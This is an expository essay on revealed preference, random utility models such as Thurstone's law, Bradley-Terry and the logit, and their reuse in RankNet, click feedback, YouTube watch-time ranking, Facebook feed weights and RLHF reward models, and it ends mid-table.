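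He separated two ways of caring about others. In sympathy, other people's welfare affects one's own. In commitment, a person acts for a reason other than their own welfare, such as duty. The woman in the earlier example who gave a month's wages to famine relief could have had either motive, and her bank statement would be the same. If news of the famine was making her miserable and giving relieved this, she acted from sympathy and may well have been better off. If she gave because she thought she ought to, and giving made her feel no better, she acted from commitment and was worse off by a month's wages.

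In *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, Osmani explains Sen's view that people often keep commitments because they feel they ought to, and value them beyond any satisfaction they bring. This is Sen's answer to economists who might say that people enjoy doing their duty, so commitment is just another source of satisfaction. The answer is convincing for great sacrifices but matters less for groceries, since few people choose something like bread out of duty.

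In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) went further and argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Erna, the dinner guest, declined the last apple but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. She breaks the weak axiom as Arrow extended it, because she chooses taking nothing over an apple in one case and an apple over taking nothing in the other. Yet both choices are consistent with her aim of eating fruit without looking greedy.

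A defender of the axiom can say that Erna faced different options, since taking the last apple is not the same as taking one of two fruits. But if every difference in circumstances makes a new option, no option appears twice, so no choice can contradict another. An economist therefore has to decide which differences matter, which requires some idea of what Erna was trying to do.

People can also learn to want only what they can get. In his Nobel lecture, Sen gave the examples of a destitute person, an exploited labourer and a housewife in a deeply unequal society, all of whom may satisfy most of their desires while remaining badly deprived.

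In 1977 John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in behaviour, from their true preferences. These are the preferences the person would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful possible reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi counted only true preferences towards welfare, and he excluded antisocial ones such as sadism and envy when adding up the welfare of a society. His approach corrects for mistaken choices, but it helps less with Sen's labourer, who may be well informed and reasoning carefully about a life with few prospects.

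### When the same person chooses differently

Behavioural economists found that choices often depend on details that seem to have nothing to do with welfare. In an experiment reported in 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various goods, including wine and a computer keyboard, at a price equal to the last two digits of their Social Security number. They then asked for the most each student would pay. Students with higher digits offered more, though the digits had no apparent bearing on how much they would benefit from the goods. This casts doubt on willingness to pay as a measure of welfare.

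Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein gave the example of a cafeteria, where customers take more of whatever food they see first and the manager has to put something first. They advised arranging the food to make customers better off by their own judgment, while leaving every dish on sale. They called such an arrangement a nudge. Another nudge is enrolling workers in a pension plan by default and letting them opt out.

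Designing a nudge requires a standard of what is better for people. Their behaviour alone cannot provide one, because they choose fruit under one arrangement and cake under another. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, say that proposals of this kind rest on assumptions, often unstated, about which choices are a proper guide to welfare. They set out to construct a standard based only on choices.

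Bernheim and Rangel separate the options from "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may affect a choice but that a planner should not count as relevant. Examples are the default, the order of presentation and the time of the decision. To tell the two apart, they ask whether a feature would stay the same if a planner made the choice instead. A car picked for the driver by a planner is still red, so colour belongs to the option, but it is no longer "chosen by the driver today", so that feature is an ancillary condition.

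They then replace revealed preference with a stricter relation. Option x is unambiguously chosen over option y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y in a relevant situation where x is also available. Suppose someone would pay up to 10 for a bottle of wine after seeing a low number, and up to 30 after seeing a high one. By this criterion, buying the bottle for 5 is better for them than going without it, and buying it for 40 is worse. The criterion doesn't rank the two options at prices between 10 and 30.

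The relation never forms a cycle. If x P* y, y P* z and z P* x all held, a person offered all three could not choose any of them, because each is never chosen when a particular one of the others is available. Yet people do choose something. Suppose the buyer of Christmas ornaments who picked box 1 over box 2, box 2 over box 3 and box 3 over box 1 is offered all three and picks box 1. The relation still ranks box 1 above box 2 and box 2 above box 3, but it no longer ranks boxes 1 and 3, because the buyer has now chosen each of them when the other was available.

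The criterion also provides no way to classify a choice that counts as relevant as a mistake. In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, a shopper takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but leaves with nothing when there are thirty. The criterion allows both the view that leaving with nothing is best for the shopper, who chose it from the full range, and the view that strawberry is best, since the shopper chooses it when the decision is less overwhelming.

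This restraint makes the criterion less useful as inconsistencies multiply. Bernheim and Rangel concede that, across all conceivable situations, people might contradict themselves so often that choice would be nearly useless as a guide. Economists would then have to exclude situations that confuse or manipulate the chooser, and justify doing so with something other than the choices themselves. The criterion also does not resolve Sen's objection, because it defines welfare by choice. The woman who gave away a month's wages out of duty counts as better off because she chose to give.

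Sugden had a different objection, aimed at economists who try to correct choices for error. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), which he wrote with Infante and Lecouteux, disputes the assumption that every person has consistent preferences underneath their biases. This assumption treats a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and makes it the economist's job to work out what the inner agent wants. But nobody has shown how such an agent would form its preferences. A customer in Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria who had perfect attention, memory and self-control might still want cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is. No reasoning error explains the switch, so there is no true preference for the manager to serve.

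The objection is weaker against Bernheim and Rangel, who assume no hidden preferences and just report that the choices conflict. Sugden would judge an economy by the opportunities people have to get whatever they turn out to want, whether or not their wants are consistent. That is a reason to keep both cake and fruit on sale, but it does not measure the customers' well-being.

### Choice by definition and choice as evidence

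In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defended standard economics against psychology and neuroscience. They argued that economic models predict choices and make no claims about the brain, so brain scans cannot refute them. They also used "welfare" to mean only what people would choose, and left the question of whether people would be happier with different goals to therapists.

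Schipper replies in *How mindless is standard economics really?* that standard economics already relies on evidence other than choices, because parts of its theory have content that no choice procedure could reveal. Defining "welfare" only as what people would choose also creates a problem, because it makes the welfare assumption true by definition. A minister who hears that a policy raises welfare then learns nothing about whether anyone's life will go better.

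Philosophers still dispute whether a preference can be just a pattern in choices. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, sets out the two main arguments against this view. The first is that inferring people's preferences from their choices requires knowing what they believe. In an example Beck borrows from Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. An observer who infers that she likes wasabi by the spoonful will predict her next meal badly. The second argument is that economists cite preferences as causes of choices. If a preference is just the choice itself, saying that Sam ate something because she preferred it only restates that she ate it.

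*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts a limited version of the first point. Economists need some facts about Sam's mind, but only to describe her options correctly. She chose what she took to be avocado, and her preference can still be a pattern in choices between options described that way. *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (Vredenburgh, 2020) answers the second point by arguing that a theory can explain by bringing many different facts under one pattern, without naming a cause.

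Opponents of this approach can claim many of the advantages its defenders cite. Treating preferences as patterns lets economists ignore the details of psychology, but Beck points out that they can ignore them equally well if a preference is a state of mind defined by what it does, whatever produces it in the brain. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare preferences to electrons, which scientists also accept as real without observing directly.

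Thoma and Vredenburgh defend a way of describing and explaining behaviour. Even if they are right, the welfare assumption needs a separate defence, which is harder to give if a preference is only a pattern. It is easy to see why getting what one values might be good for a person, but much less clear why continuing a pattern would be.

Hausman's *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) offers the most defensible version of the link between choice and well-being. He treats a preference as a person's overall comparison of the options, based on everything that matters to them. He argues that people's preferences are good evidence of what is good for them if they are choosing with their own interests in mind, know the relevant facts and judge well what will benefit them, but he denies that well-being consists in satisfying preferences. When one of these conditions isn't met, preferences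 are no longer good evidence. This account is consistent with both Sen's cases of duty and the students' bids for wine, because it doesn't assume that every choice reveals welfare.

On this view, a planner may presume that people's choices serve them well until there is evidence against it. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* proposes such a presumption, which can be set aside if, for example, people's choices bring early death or serious illness and too little in return. The presumption is strongest when an informed person picks between familiar options for their own use and would pick the same one however the options were presented. It does not justify adding up different people's willingness to pay as though money mattered equally to all of them, or concluding that people who choose something more often are living better.

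Economists had worked through most of this before software companies began treating users' behaviour as a measure of value. Robbins's attack dates from the 1930s, and the last of Sen's three papers appeared in May 1993, when few people used the web and almost nobody counted clicks.

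## Random utility: the formula that treats inconsistent choices as noise

A shopper who chooses rye bread over white on Monday and white over rye on Tuesday, at the same prices, violates Samuelson's weak axiom. People often reverse their choices like this, and psychologists had started using such reversals as data a decade before Samuelson's paper. If a shopper chooses rye on 73 days out of 100, the split suggests how strongly they prefer it, whereas always choosing rye shows only that they prefer it.

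The random utility model grew out of this work. In it, a person picks the option for which utility plus a random term is highest, so the model predicts how often people will choose each option rather than what they will choose on a given day.

### Thurstone's scale for handwriting

The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out the basic idea in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Psychologists already knew that people do not always give the same answer when asked repeatedly which of two similar weights is heavier. Thurstone applied their method of comparison to qualities that have no physical measure, such as the excellence of handwriting or children's drawings.

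He supposed that a sample of handwriting makes a slightly different impression each time a judge looks at it. The impressions cluster around a most common value, and the judge prefers whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. If the usual impressions of two samples are far apart, the better one nearly always wins. If they are close, the fluctuations often reverse the result. Thurstone's law turns the share of wins into a distance:

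S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

S₁ and S₂ are the samples' positions on the scale, σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much each impression fluctuates, and r is the correlation between the fluctuations. r may be positive because a judge in a generous mood thinks better of both samples, or negative because a very fine sample makes its neighbour look worse. x₁₂ is the share of wins converted into standard deviations on a normal curve.

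In the simplest version, every sample fluctuates equally and r is zero. Thurstone thought this acceptable for rough measurement. If the first sample wins 73% of the comparisons, x₁₂ is 0.61, and the samples are 0.87 standard deviations apart.

In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone noted that there is no objective test of whether a judgment of this kind is correct, so the shares record only how often judgments agree. He called the scale "at best an artificial construct" and did not claim that the usual impression was the right one. The noise assumption goes further by treating the centre of the fluctuations as a person's true preference and everything else as error.

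### The Bradley–Terry formula and Luce's axiom

According to Hamilton and colleagues, researchers did little with paired comparisons for the next quarter of a century. Then in 1952 the statisticians Bradley and Terry published the formula that carries their names. It gives each option a positive number π, and the probability that option 1 beats option 2 is

P = π₁ / (π₁ + π₂).

Most users work with scores, which are the logarithms of these numbers. If d is the first score minus the second, the formula becomes

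P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

If rye scores 1 point more than white, π is 2.72 times as large for rye, and the shopper takes rye with probability 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%. The probability is 50% for a gap of 0 points, 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3.

This S-shaped curve, called the logistic curve, is very close to the one Thurstone's normal distribution produces. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data about equally well, so data rarely show which is right.

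The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 without mentioning fluctuations. Under his choice axiom, removing an option leaves the ratios between the probabilities of choosing the others unchanged. If a shopper takes rye on 50% of visits, white on 30% and crackers on 20%, and the crackers sell out, rye should rise to 62.5% and white to 37.5%, which keeps their ratio at five to three. The axiom holds exactly when each option has a number π and the probability of choosing it is its π divided by the sum for all available options. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

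Luce defended the axiom only for simple decisions. He expected it to fail when people first choose a category and then an option within it.

### From utility to the logit formula

In 1960 the economist Jacob Marschak connected this research to utility theory by treating Thurstone's fluctuating impressions as fluctuating utilities. In his model, a person picks the option with the highest utility, as economists had assumed, but part of that utility is random.

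Let the utilities of two options be v₁ + ε₁ and v₂ + ε₂, where each v is fixed and each ε is random. Suppose the random terms are independent and follow an extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability that ε falls below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ). The person picks option 1 whenever ε₂ is less than ε₁ + d, where d is v₁ − v₂.

If ε₁ equals x, the probability of this is exp(−e⁻ˣe⁻ᵈ). To find the overall probability, one weights this by the density of ε₁ at x, which is e⁻ˣ exp(−e⁻ˣ), and integrates over all values of x:

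P = ∫ e⁻ˣ exp(−e⁻ˣ(1 + e⁻ᵈ)) dx.

Substituting t = e⁻ˣ gives the integral of exp(−t(1 + e⁻ᵈ)) from zero to infinity, so

P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with utilities as scores. With more than two options, the probability of choosing option i is e to the power vᵢ, divided by the sum of e to the power vⱼ over all options j. Economists call this the logit model, or the binary logit when there are two options.

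Hamilton and colleagues describe a justification for Gumbel-distributed errors that Thompson and Singh gave in 1967, borrowing from psychology. A sensation roughly follows a normal curve if it is the average of many small stimuli, which leads to Thurstone's model, and often follows a Gumbel curve if it is the strongest of many stimuli, which leads to Bradley and Terry's. Most economists use the Gumbel distribution simply because it gives the integral a closed-form solution.

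Daniel McFadden made the logit model a standard tool of economics in 1974. He recalls in *Economic Choices* (2000) that before the 1960s, economists who tested their theories usually had only market-level or national data and treated the market as one representative consumer. McFadden wanted to explain individual choices between separate options, such as driving to work or taking the bus. In his model, v depends on features an analyst can record, such as the cost and length of the journey, so the model can also predict how people will respond when a fare changes.

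The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) notes that versions of the logit model had existed for some time. McFadden's innovation was to derive it from an economic theory of how a population chooses. In Access Magazine, McFadden credits "work in psychology by Thurstone, Marschak, and Luce", although Marschak was an economist. This borrowing is well documented and went mostly from psychology to economics.

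### One wavering person or a divided crowd

Psychologists and economists used the same formula but disagreed about where the randomness came from. In the Academy's account, the psychologists thought that an individual's choices were themselves probabilistic. McFadden assumed that each person knows exactly what they want, and that the choices look random only because the analyst lacks information about people and their options.

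A score gap of 1 fits both views. One shopper might take rye on 73 days out of 100 and white on the other 27, or 100 shoppers might visit once each, of whom 73 always take rye and 27 always take white. The formula gives the same scores in both cases because the tally is the same.

A dataset with one answer per person can't distinguish these cases, but an analyst could do so by asking everyone twice. In the divided crowd, all 100 people would repeat their first answer. If instead each person had a 73% chance of choosing rye each time, only about 61 would be expected to give the same answer twice (0.73² + 0.27² = 0.61).

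The distinction matters a great deal for welfare. If the choices of white are slips by people who prefer rye, a shop that stocks only rye does them no harm. If they come from 27 people who want white, stocking only rye makes all 27 worse off. The random term represents a mistake in the first case, which is the only one that needs the noise assumption. In the second, it represents part of what people want.

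Thurstone saw part of this problem. He would pool the judgments of many people, each comparing every pair once, but only if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of the samples.

Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, argues that fitting a random utility model to many people's comparisons assumes that they share one hidden true preference and report it with errors. She argues that this assumption is wrong when people disagree because they hold different values. The criticism applies to the noise interpretation, but McFadden's model allows for real differences in taste. Even in his model, the fixed part of utility describes a typical person, whose preferences many people may not share. Rawat concludes that a score estimated from pooled comparisons implicitly weighs people against one another, and that the weighting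 depends partly on whom the researchers happened to ask.

### Patterns that the formula cannot represent

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the results of some comparisons also determine the results of others. If rye beats white 73% of the time and white beats crackers 73% of the time, rye scores 1 point higher than white, and white scores 1 point higher than crackers. Rye is then 2 points ahead of crackers and must beat them 88% of the time. Rawat points out that this is stricter than the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which restricts the order of a person's preferences but not how often they choose each option.

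Suppose the buyer of Christmas ornaments, whose choices between three boxes form a cycle, makes each choice in the cycle 73 times out of 100. Given how often each pair was compared, the formula's estimates depend only on how many comparisons each box won. All three boxes won equally often, so they get equal scores, and the model predicts a 50% split for every pair, which treats a stable pattern as pure noise. The raw percentages would reveal the pattern, but somebody who saw only the scores would conclude that the buyer didn't care which box they got.

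### What the choices leave undetermined

Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, because the formula uses only the differences. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and a positive score does not mean an option is good. A person choosing between two bad meals produces the same kind of data as one choosing between two good meals. Thurstone dealt with the lack of a natural zero by picking one sample as the zero point, and he used the size of its fluctuations as the unit.

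The unit is also arbitrary. Doubling every utility and the size of the random terms leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Suppose one shopper takes rye 73% of the time and another 88%. Their score gaps are 1 and 2, but this doesn't show that the second shopper cares twice as much about rye. The two may care equally, with random terms half as large for the second shopper. The scores therefore don't solve Robbins's problem of comparing different people's utilities, even though they look like measurements.

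The formula also can't produce finite scores for a perfectly consistent person. If the shopper takes rye every time, a larger gap between the scores always fits the data better, so the estimate grows without limit. The scores are finite only if, however one divides the options into two groups, each group contains an option that was chosen at least once over an option in the other.

### The red bus and the blue bus

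Luce's axiom has an awkward consequence when two options are close substitutes. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds an otherwise identical blue bus.

| | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the blue bus | 50% | 50% | – |
| Logit forecast | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Plausible outcome | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The logit model keeps the ratio of drivers to red bus passengers at one to one and gives identical buses equal shares, so it predicts that a third of the drivers will switch to the bus because of a new paint colour. With nine colours of bus, it would predict that 90% of the town goes by bus.

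Under this property, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on what else is available. Gérard Debreu raised the objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book. In the random utility version, the problem comes from assuming that the random terms are independent. Somebody who dislikes buses for reasons the analyst can't see will dislike both colours, so the random terms for the two buses should be correlated.

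The same property is useful when the options really are distinct. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that it lets an analyst study the choice between two options using data only from people who chose one or the other. The property also makes it easier to use samples selected by what people chose, after correcting for that selection. Such samples are much easier to obtain than samples of the whole population.

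McFadden acknowledged the problem and worked on ways to detect and address it. In 1984 he and Jerry Hausman proposed a test that compares the model's estimates from the full set of options with its estimates after some options are removed. If the property holds, the two should not differ systematically. The nested logit model lets related options share unobserved influences, for example by treating commuters as if they first chose between car and bus and then, if they chose the bus, picked a colour. The mixed logit model combines groups of people with different tastes, and McFadden and Kenneth Train showed that it can approximate any well-behaved random utility model as closely as one likes.

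When people compare only two options at a time, they never see the red and blue buses alongside a third option, so the problem doesn't show up in the data. It appears when someone uses the resulting scores to predict choices from a longer list.

### RankNet and web search

Scores are useful to a search engine because it has to put pages in order. In the field of learning to rank, computer scientists train a program on examples of good orderings so that it can order items it has not seen before. In *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005) at Microsoft described a well-known example called RankNet. They trained a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, to score how well a web page matched a search. Its input was 569 facts about the page and the search, many of them counts. Hired judges had rated some pages from 1 for a poor match to 5 for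 an excellent one.

The researchers turned these ratings into about 3.5 million pairs of pages for the same search. For each pair, RankNet computes the difference d between the score of the page that should rank higher and the score of the other. It then applies the penalty

log(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability that the better page wins. If the better page scores 1 point higher than the other, the penalty is 0.31. If the scores are equal, it is 0.69, and if the better page scores 1 point lower, it is 1.31. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty, which pushes the better page's score up and the other's down. When the network puts a pair in the wrong order, the penalty grows roughly in proportion to the gap between the scores, so a few mistaken ratings distort training less than they would if the penalty grew with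 the square of the gap.

On searches held back for testing, RankNet scored 0.488 and the best competing method scored 0.460. These scores measure ranking quality, with most weight on the top results, and a perfect ordering scores 1. Burges recalls in Microsoft's retrospective *RankNet* that the previous system took several days to train on a cluster of computers, while RankNet took a couple of hours on one machine.

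The RankNet researchers used the formula differently from Thurstone, who used inconsistent judgments to measure distances. They derived their pairs from ratings, so the pairs for any one search could not contradict each other. They also trained the network as if every preference between differently rated pages were certain. They mentioned that one could ask several people about each pair and train on the percentages, but did not do so in these experiments. Because the data contained no inconsistent preferences, the logistic curve served mainly as a smooth penalty for putting pages in the wrong order.

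Microsoft's next ranking method, LambdaRank, moved further from a model of choice. RankNet made large adjustments to fix mistakes far down the list, which few people would see. LambdaRank therefore multiplied each adjustment by how much swapping the two pages would improve the quality measure, so the adjustment's size depended on the pages' positions as well as on the probability that one beats the other.

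The RankNet paper offers little evidence that its formula came from economics. Its 18 references include no work by Thurstone, Luce, Marschak or McFadden. Burges and colleagues credit the logistic function to a 1988 paper on neural networks by Eric Baum and Frank Wilczek. They also work out how probabilities combine along a chain, so that if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A beats C 69% of the time. For this they cite a similar argument in a 1991 neural network paper. The statistician I. J. Good had used the equivalent rule for odds in 1955.

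The RankNet paper cites Bradley and Terry, but only to say that a model of that form is "overly restrictive", because it cannot represent a ranking in which A is certain to beat B and B is certain to beat C. But RankNet's own formula reaches certainty only when the gap between scores is infinite, and for any finite scores it gives exactly the Bradley–Terry probabilities. The researchers knew of the older formula but seem to have partly reinvented it without recognizing it.

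RankNet nevertheless resembles McFadden's model more closely than Bradley and Terry's. Bradley and Terry gave each item its own score, so their basic model cannot score an item that nobody has compared. McFadden and the RankNet researchers both calculated scores from an item's features, which lets their models score new bus routes and new web pages. But RankNet used those features to predict how a hired judge would rate a page, and its training data included no choices by the people searching. Other researchers built training pairs from users' clicks.

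The same formula is now standard in RLHF, and Lambert (2026) opens the reward model chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with it. Rawat identifies it as a binary logit in which the options are whole chatbot answers. He traces a line from McFadden's logit through economists' models of repeated choice and computer scientists' methods for inferring goals to a 2023 technique that trains chatbots directly on comparisons. This account is good on how the equations are related but less reliable on who learned from whom, since Rawat's own work with Rust found that the computer scientists' methods originated independently.

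## Clicks and viewing time as evidence of what users want

Microsoft had to pay judges to rate the pages that trained RankNet. By then, other researchers had spent more than ten years testing a cheaper source of evidence called implicit feedback, which is behaviour such as clicks, viewing time or purchases, recorded without asking the user anything. The early researchers checked this behaviour against what people said they liked, but companies later set out to predict and increase the behaviour itself.

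### Reading time on Usenet

Much of the early work used Usenet, a collection of discussion groups that carried at least 50,000 new messages a day by the mid-1990s. Readers wanted help finding the few messages worth opening. Filtering programs of the time mostly relied on readers to describe their interests in keywords and rules, which added work for people who already had too much to read. *Information Filtering Based on User Behavior Analysis and Best Match Text Retrieval* (Morita and Shinoda, 1994) proposed observing readers' behavior instead.

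A six-week study of eight users found that people spent longer on messages they rated as interesting. The study also simulated message filters, as Oard and Kim describe in *Modeling Information Content Using Observable Behavior*. Surprisingly, a filter that counted every message read for more than 20 seconds as interesting found more of the interesting messages, and let through fewer dull ones, than a filter based on the users' own ratings.

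GroupLens, a project begun by researchers at MIT and the University of Minnesota, started with ratings from 1 to 5 that readers gave each message. The system predicted a reader's rating for a new message from the ratings of people who had agreed with that reader before. The software also recorded reading time but did not yet use it for predictions (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994, *GroupLens*).

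*GroupLens* (Konstan, Miller and colleagues, 1997) reports a 1996 public trial in which 250 volunteers submitted 47,569 ratings of Usenet messages in seven weeks. Rating a message took at most one extra keystroke, yet in busy newsgroups users rated as few as 1 or 2% of the messages. More than half of the volunteers stopped rating regularly after a couple of weeks, and some told the researchers that they would rather not think about what score to give. Predictions based on reading time were nearly as accurate as predictions based on ratings, and there was far more data on reading time.

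In this trial, "accurate" meant close to the score the reader gave when asked. The researchers used revealed preferences in place of stated ones but still measured accuracy against the stated ones.

Reading time was a less reliable sign of relevance in other studies. Oard and Kim report a later experiment in which every journal article that people printed was relevant, but many of those articles had been on screen only briefly. In 2004 Diane Kelly and Nicholas Belkin found that reading time did not indicate whether a search result was relevant, because it varied too much between people and tasks. People may also spend a long time on a page either because it fascinates them or because it is badly written.

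### A click as a comparison

Search engines record enormous numbers of clicks, but a click doesn't necessarily show that a page is good. Thorsten Joachims, a computer scientist at Cornell, had evidence of this from an earlier search engine. Users judged three of its ranking methods to be very different in quality, but the average position of the links they clicked was almost the same under all three. People seemed to click the most promising links near the top of the list, however good the list was.

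*Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) proposed treating a click as a comparison between the clicked result and the results the user skipped above it. Suppose a user reads the results from the top and clicks the first, third and seventh. They must have seen the second result before clicking the third, and decided against it, so the third is probably more relevant than the second. By the same reasoning, the seventh is probably more relevant than the second, fourth, fifth and sixth. The click on the first result yields no comparison, because the user skipped nothing to reach it.

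Joachims's inference from clicks has the same form as Samuelson's inference from purchases, with the links a searcher has seen in place of the bundles a shopper could afford. Joachims assumed that users preferred the link they clicked only to other links they had probably looked at, and he expected this to be true more often than chance, but not every time.

He then needed a program that could learn from such comparisons. His "ranking SVM" gives each page a score by multiplying facts about the page and the search by adjustable weights and adding up the results. Writing x for the list of facts and w for the weights, each comparison in which page a beats page b becomes a condition:

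w·xₐ > w·x_b.

The program looks for weights that violate these conditions as little as possible while keeping the scores of winners and losers well apart. Unlike the random utility model, it does not explain why a user might choose inconsistently, and only adds a penalty for each comparison it cannot fit.

About 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund used the system as their regular search engine. Joachims trained it on 260 searches, then mixed its results with Google's in a single list so that users could not tell which engine a result came from. Users clicked more of the new system's top results in 29 searches and more of Google's in 13. The other 46 searches were ties or had no clicks. Clicks were both the training data and the test, although Joachims cited earlier work in which this kind of test agreed with human judgments of relevance.

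He also pointed out that a system gets feedback only on the links it shows, so its past rankings affect what it can learn next. This problem grew more important as others took up the idea.

### What an eye tracker found

Joachims had assumed that people read results from top to bottom. Joachims, Granka and colleagues tested this in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005) by recording the eye movements of Cornell students while they used Google to answer ten questions, such as where to find the tallest mountain in New York. The researchers got usable recordings of 29 students in the first phase and 16 in the second. In the second phase, they secretly altered the results for some students, either swapping the top two or reversing the whole page. None of the students suspected anything. Five judges also ranked the results by how promising they looked, without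 seeing Google's order.

Students mostly read downwards, but they skipped some results. Before clicking the third result, they had looked at the second result 83% of the time and the first 74% of the time. Joachims's rule therefore counts some links as rejected that the student had not read.

The rule still did fairly well. In the first phase, its comparisons matched the judges' 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two judges agreed with each other 90% of the time, which is about the best any method could be expected to do. When the judges assessed the web pages themselves instead of the short descriptions on the results page, the rule's comparisons matched theirs 78% of the time.

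The study also measured position bias, the tendency to click a result because it is high on the page. Students looked at the top two results about equally often, so any difference in clicks between them was not simply a matter of what they saw. The researchers counted the searches in which a student clicked only one of the two:

| Order shown | Result the judges preferred | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
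|---|---|---|---|
| Google's | First | 19 | 1 |
| Google's | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

Across both orders, the students chose the better result 34 times out of 36 when it was listed first, but only 9 times out of 24 when it was second. The numbers are small, but the difference is too large to be chance. Joachims and colleagues concluded that the students trusted Google to put the best result first. The stability assumption failed because changing the order reversed the typical choice.

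Clicks also depended on the quality of the other results. When the researchers reversed the order of the results, students clicked links that the judges thought were worse, because the links around them were worse too. A click therefore shows only that a result looked better than those around it, not that the page it links to is good.

Joachims's rule partly avoids position bias because it counts a click only when the user has passed over a higher result. Other rules can look better than they are. One treated a clicked result as better than the unclicked one just below it, and agreed with the judges 84% of the time in the first phase. Much of that apparent agreement came from Google's ranking, which was already fairly good. Someone who blindly clicked the first result on every page would have scored 62% under the same rule.

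### Netflix and YouTube change the target

Netflix at first relied heavily on ratings. In 2006 its business was still mostly mailing DVDs, and it could not tell whether a member had watched a disc, let alone finished it, so ratings were the best evidence it had of what members liked. That year it offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its members' star ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, and it paid the prize in 2009.

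Streaming let Netflix record what people played, when they stopped and what they watched next. Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, who worked on its recommendations, wrote in 2012 that Netflix had never put the full winning entry from the Netflix Prize into use. The extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering work, and the company was no longer focused on predicting star ratings. In 2017 it replaced the stars with a thumbs up or down. Todd Yellin, a Netflix vice president, said that what members watched had become more important than how they rated it. They might give a serious documentary five stars and a silly comedy three, but watch the comedy more often.

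Netflix members who rate documentaries highly but spend their evenings watching other things may be rating films as they think they ought to and watching what they really like. Or they may want to watch more documentaries but be too tired after work. The viewing record fits both explanations. By choosing viewing as its target, Netflix in effect assumed the first.

Until 2012, YouTube's recommendations favoured videos that people were likely to click, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. YouTube then switched to watch time, the number of minutes people spend on a video. By the old measure, the change made the product worse. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive at YouTube, later recalled that views immediately fell by 20%.

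In 2016 Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin of Google published *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, which explains how the system worked. One network picks a few hundred candidates from millions of videos, and a second ranks them by expected watch time each time YouTube shows a video to someone. To train the second network, the engineers used logistic regression, which has the same S-shaped curve as the logit model, and normally learns the odds of a click. But they gave each clicked example a weight equal to the minutes watched, and each unclicked example a weight of 1. If YouTube shows a video N times, k people click it and they watch for T₁, …, Tₖ minutes, the network learns to output approximately

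(T₁ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k).

When few people click, N − k is close to N, so this is close to the average watch time per showing.

Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. Twenty people click a cooking lesson and watch for 6 minutes on average, for a total of 120 minutes. Sixty people click a video with a shocking thumbnail and stop watching after a minute, for a total of 60 minutes. Dividing each total by the number of times the video was shown but not clicked gives 120 / 980, or 0.12, for the cooking lesson and 60 / 940, or 0.06, for the shocking video. The shocking video ranks first by clicks, with three times as many, but the cooking lesson ranks first by watch time, with twice as much.

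Watch time has its own bias, toward longer videos. A three-minute song that everyone plays to the end scores half as much as a lecture that the same number of people abandon after six minutes. Treating the lecture as twice as valuable assumes that a minute is worth the same whatever people are watching. Adding up consumer surplus relies on a similar assumption, that a unit of money is worth the same to everyone.

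YouTube had ratings from thumbs and surveys, but Covington and colleagues trained their system on viewing data because there was far more of it, particularly for obscure videos that hardly anyone had rated. Researchers in the 1990s had given much the same reason. By 2016, though, the engineers were using watch time as the goal and no longer had to show that it matched users' ratings.

### Facebook's weights

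A social network records many kinds of behaviour at once and has to combine them. The usual method is to predict the probability of each action if a user sees a post, multiply each probability by a weight, and add up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

Here p₁ might be the probability that the user likes the post, and p₂ the probability that they comment on it. The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed.

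In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", and said he expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall. He cited research suggesting that people feel better when they use social media to connect with people they care about than when they passively read or watch. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal used internal documents to report the weights the feed gave to different interactions. A like counted for 1 point, a reaction such as a heart or an angry face for 5, and a significant comment for 30, with adjustments for how close the two people were.

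Suppose a user could see a photo of a friend's dog or an argument about parking, and that likes and comments are the only actions that count:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts 5 | Score if a comment counts 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
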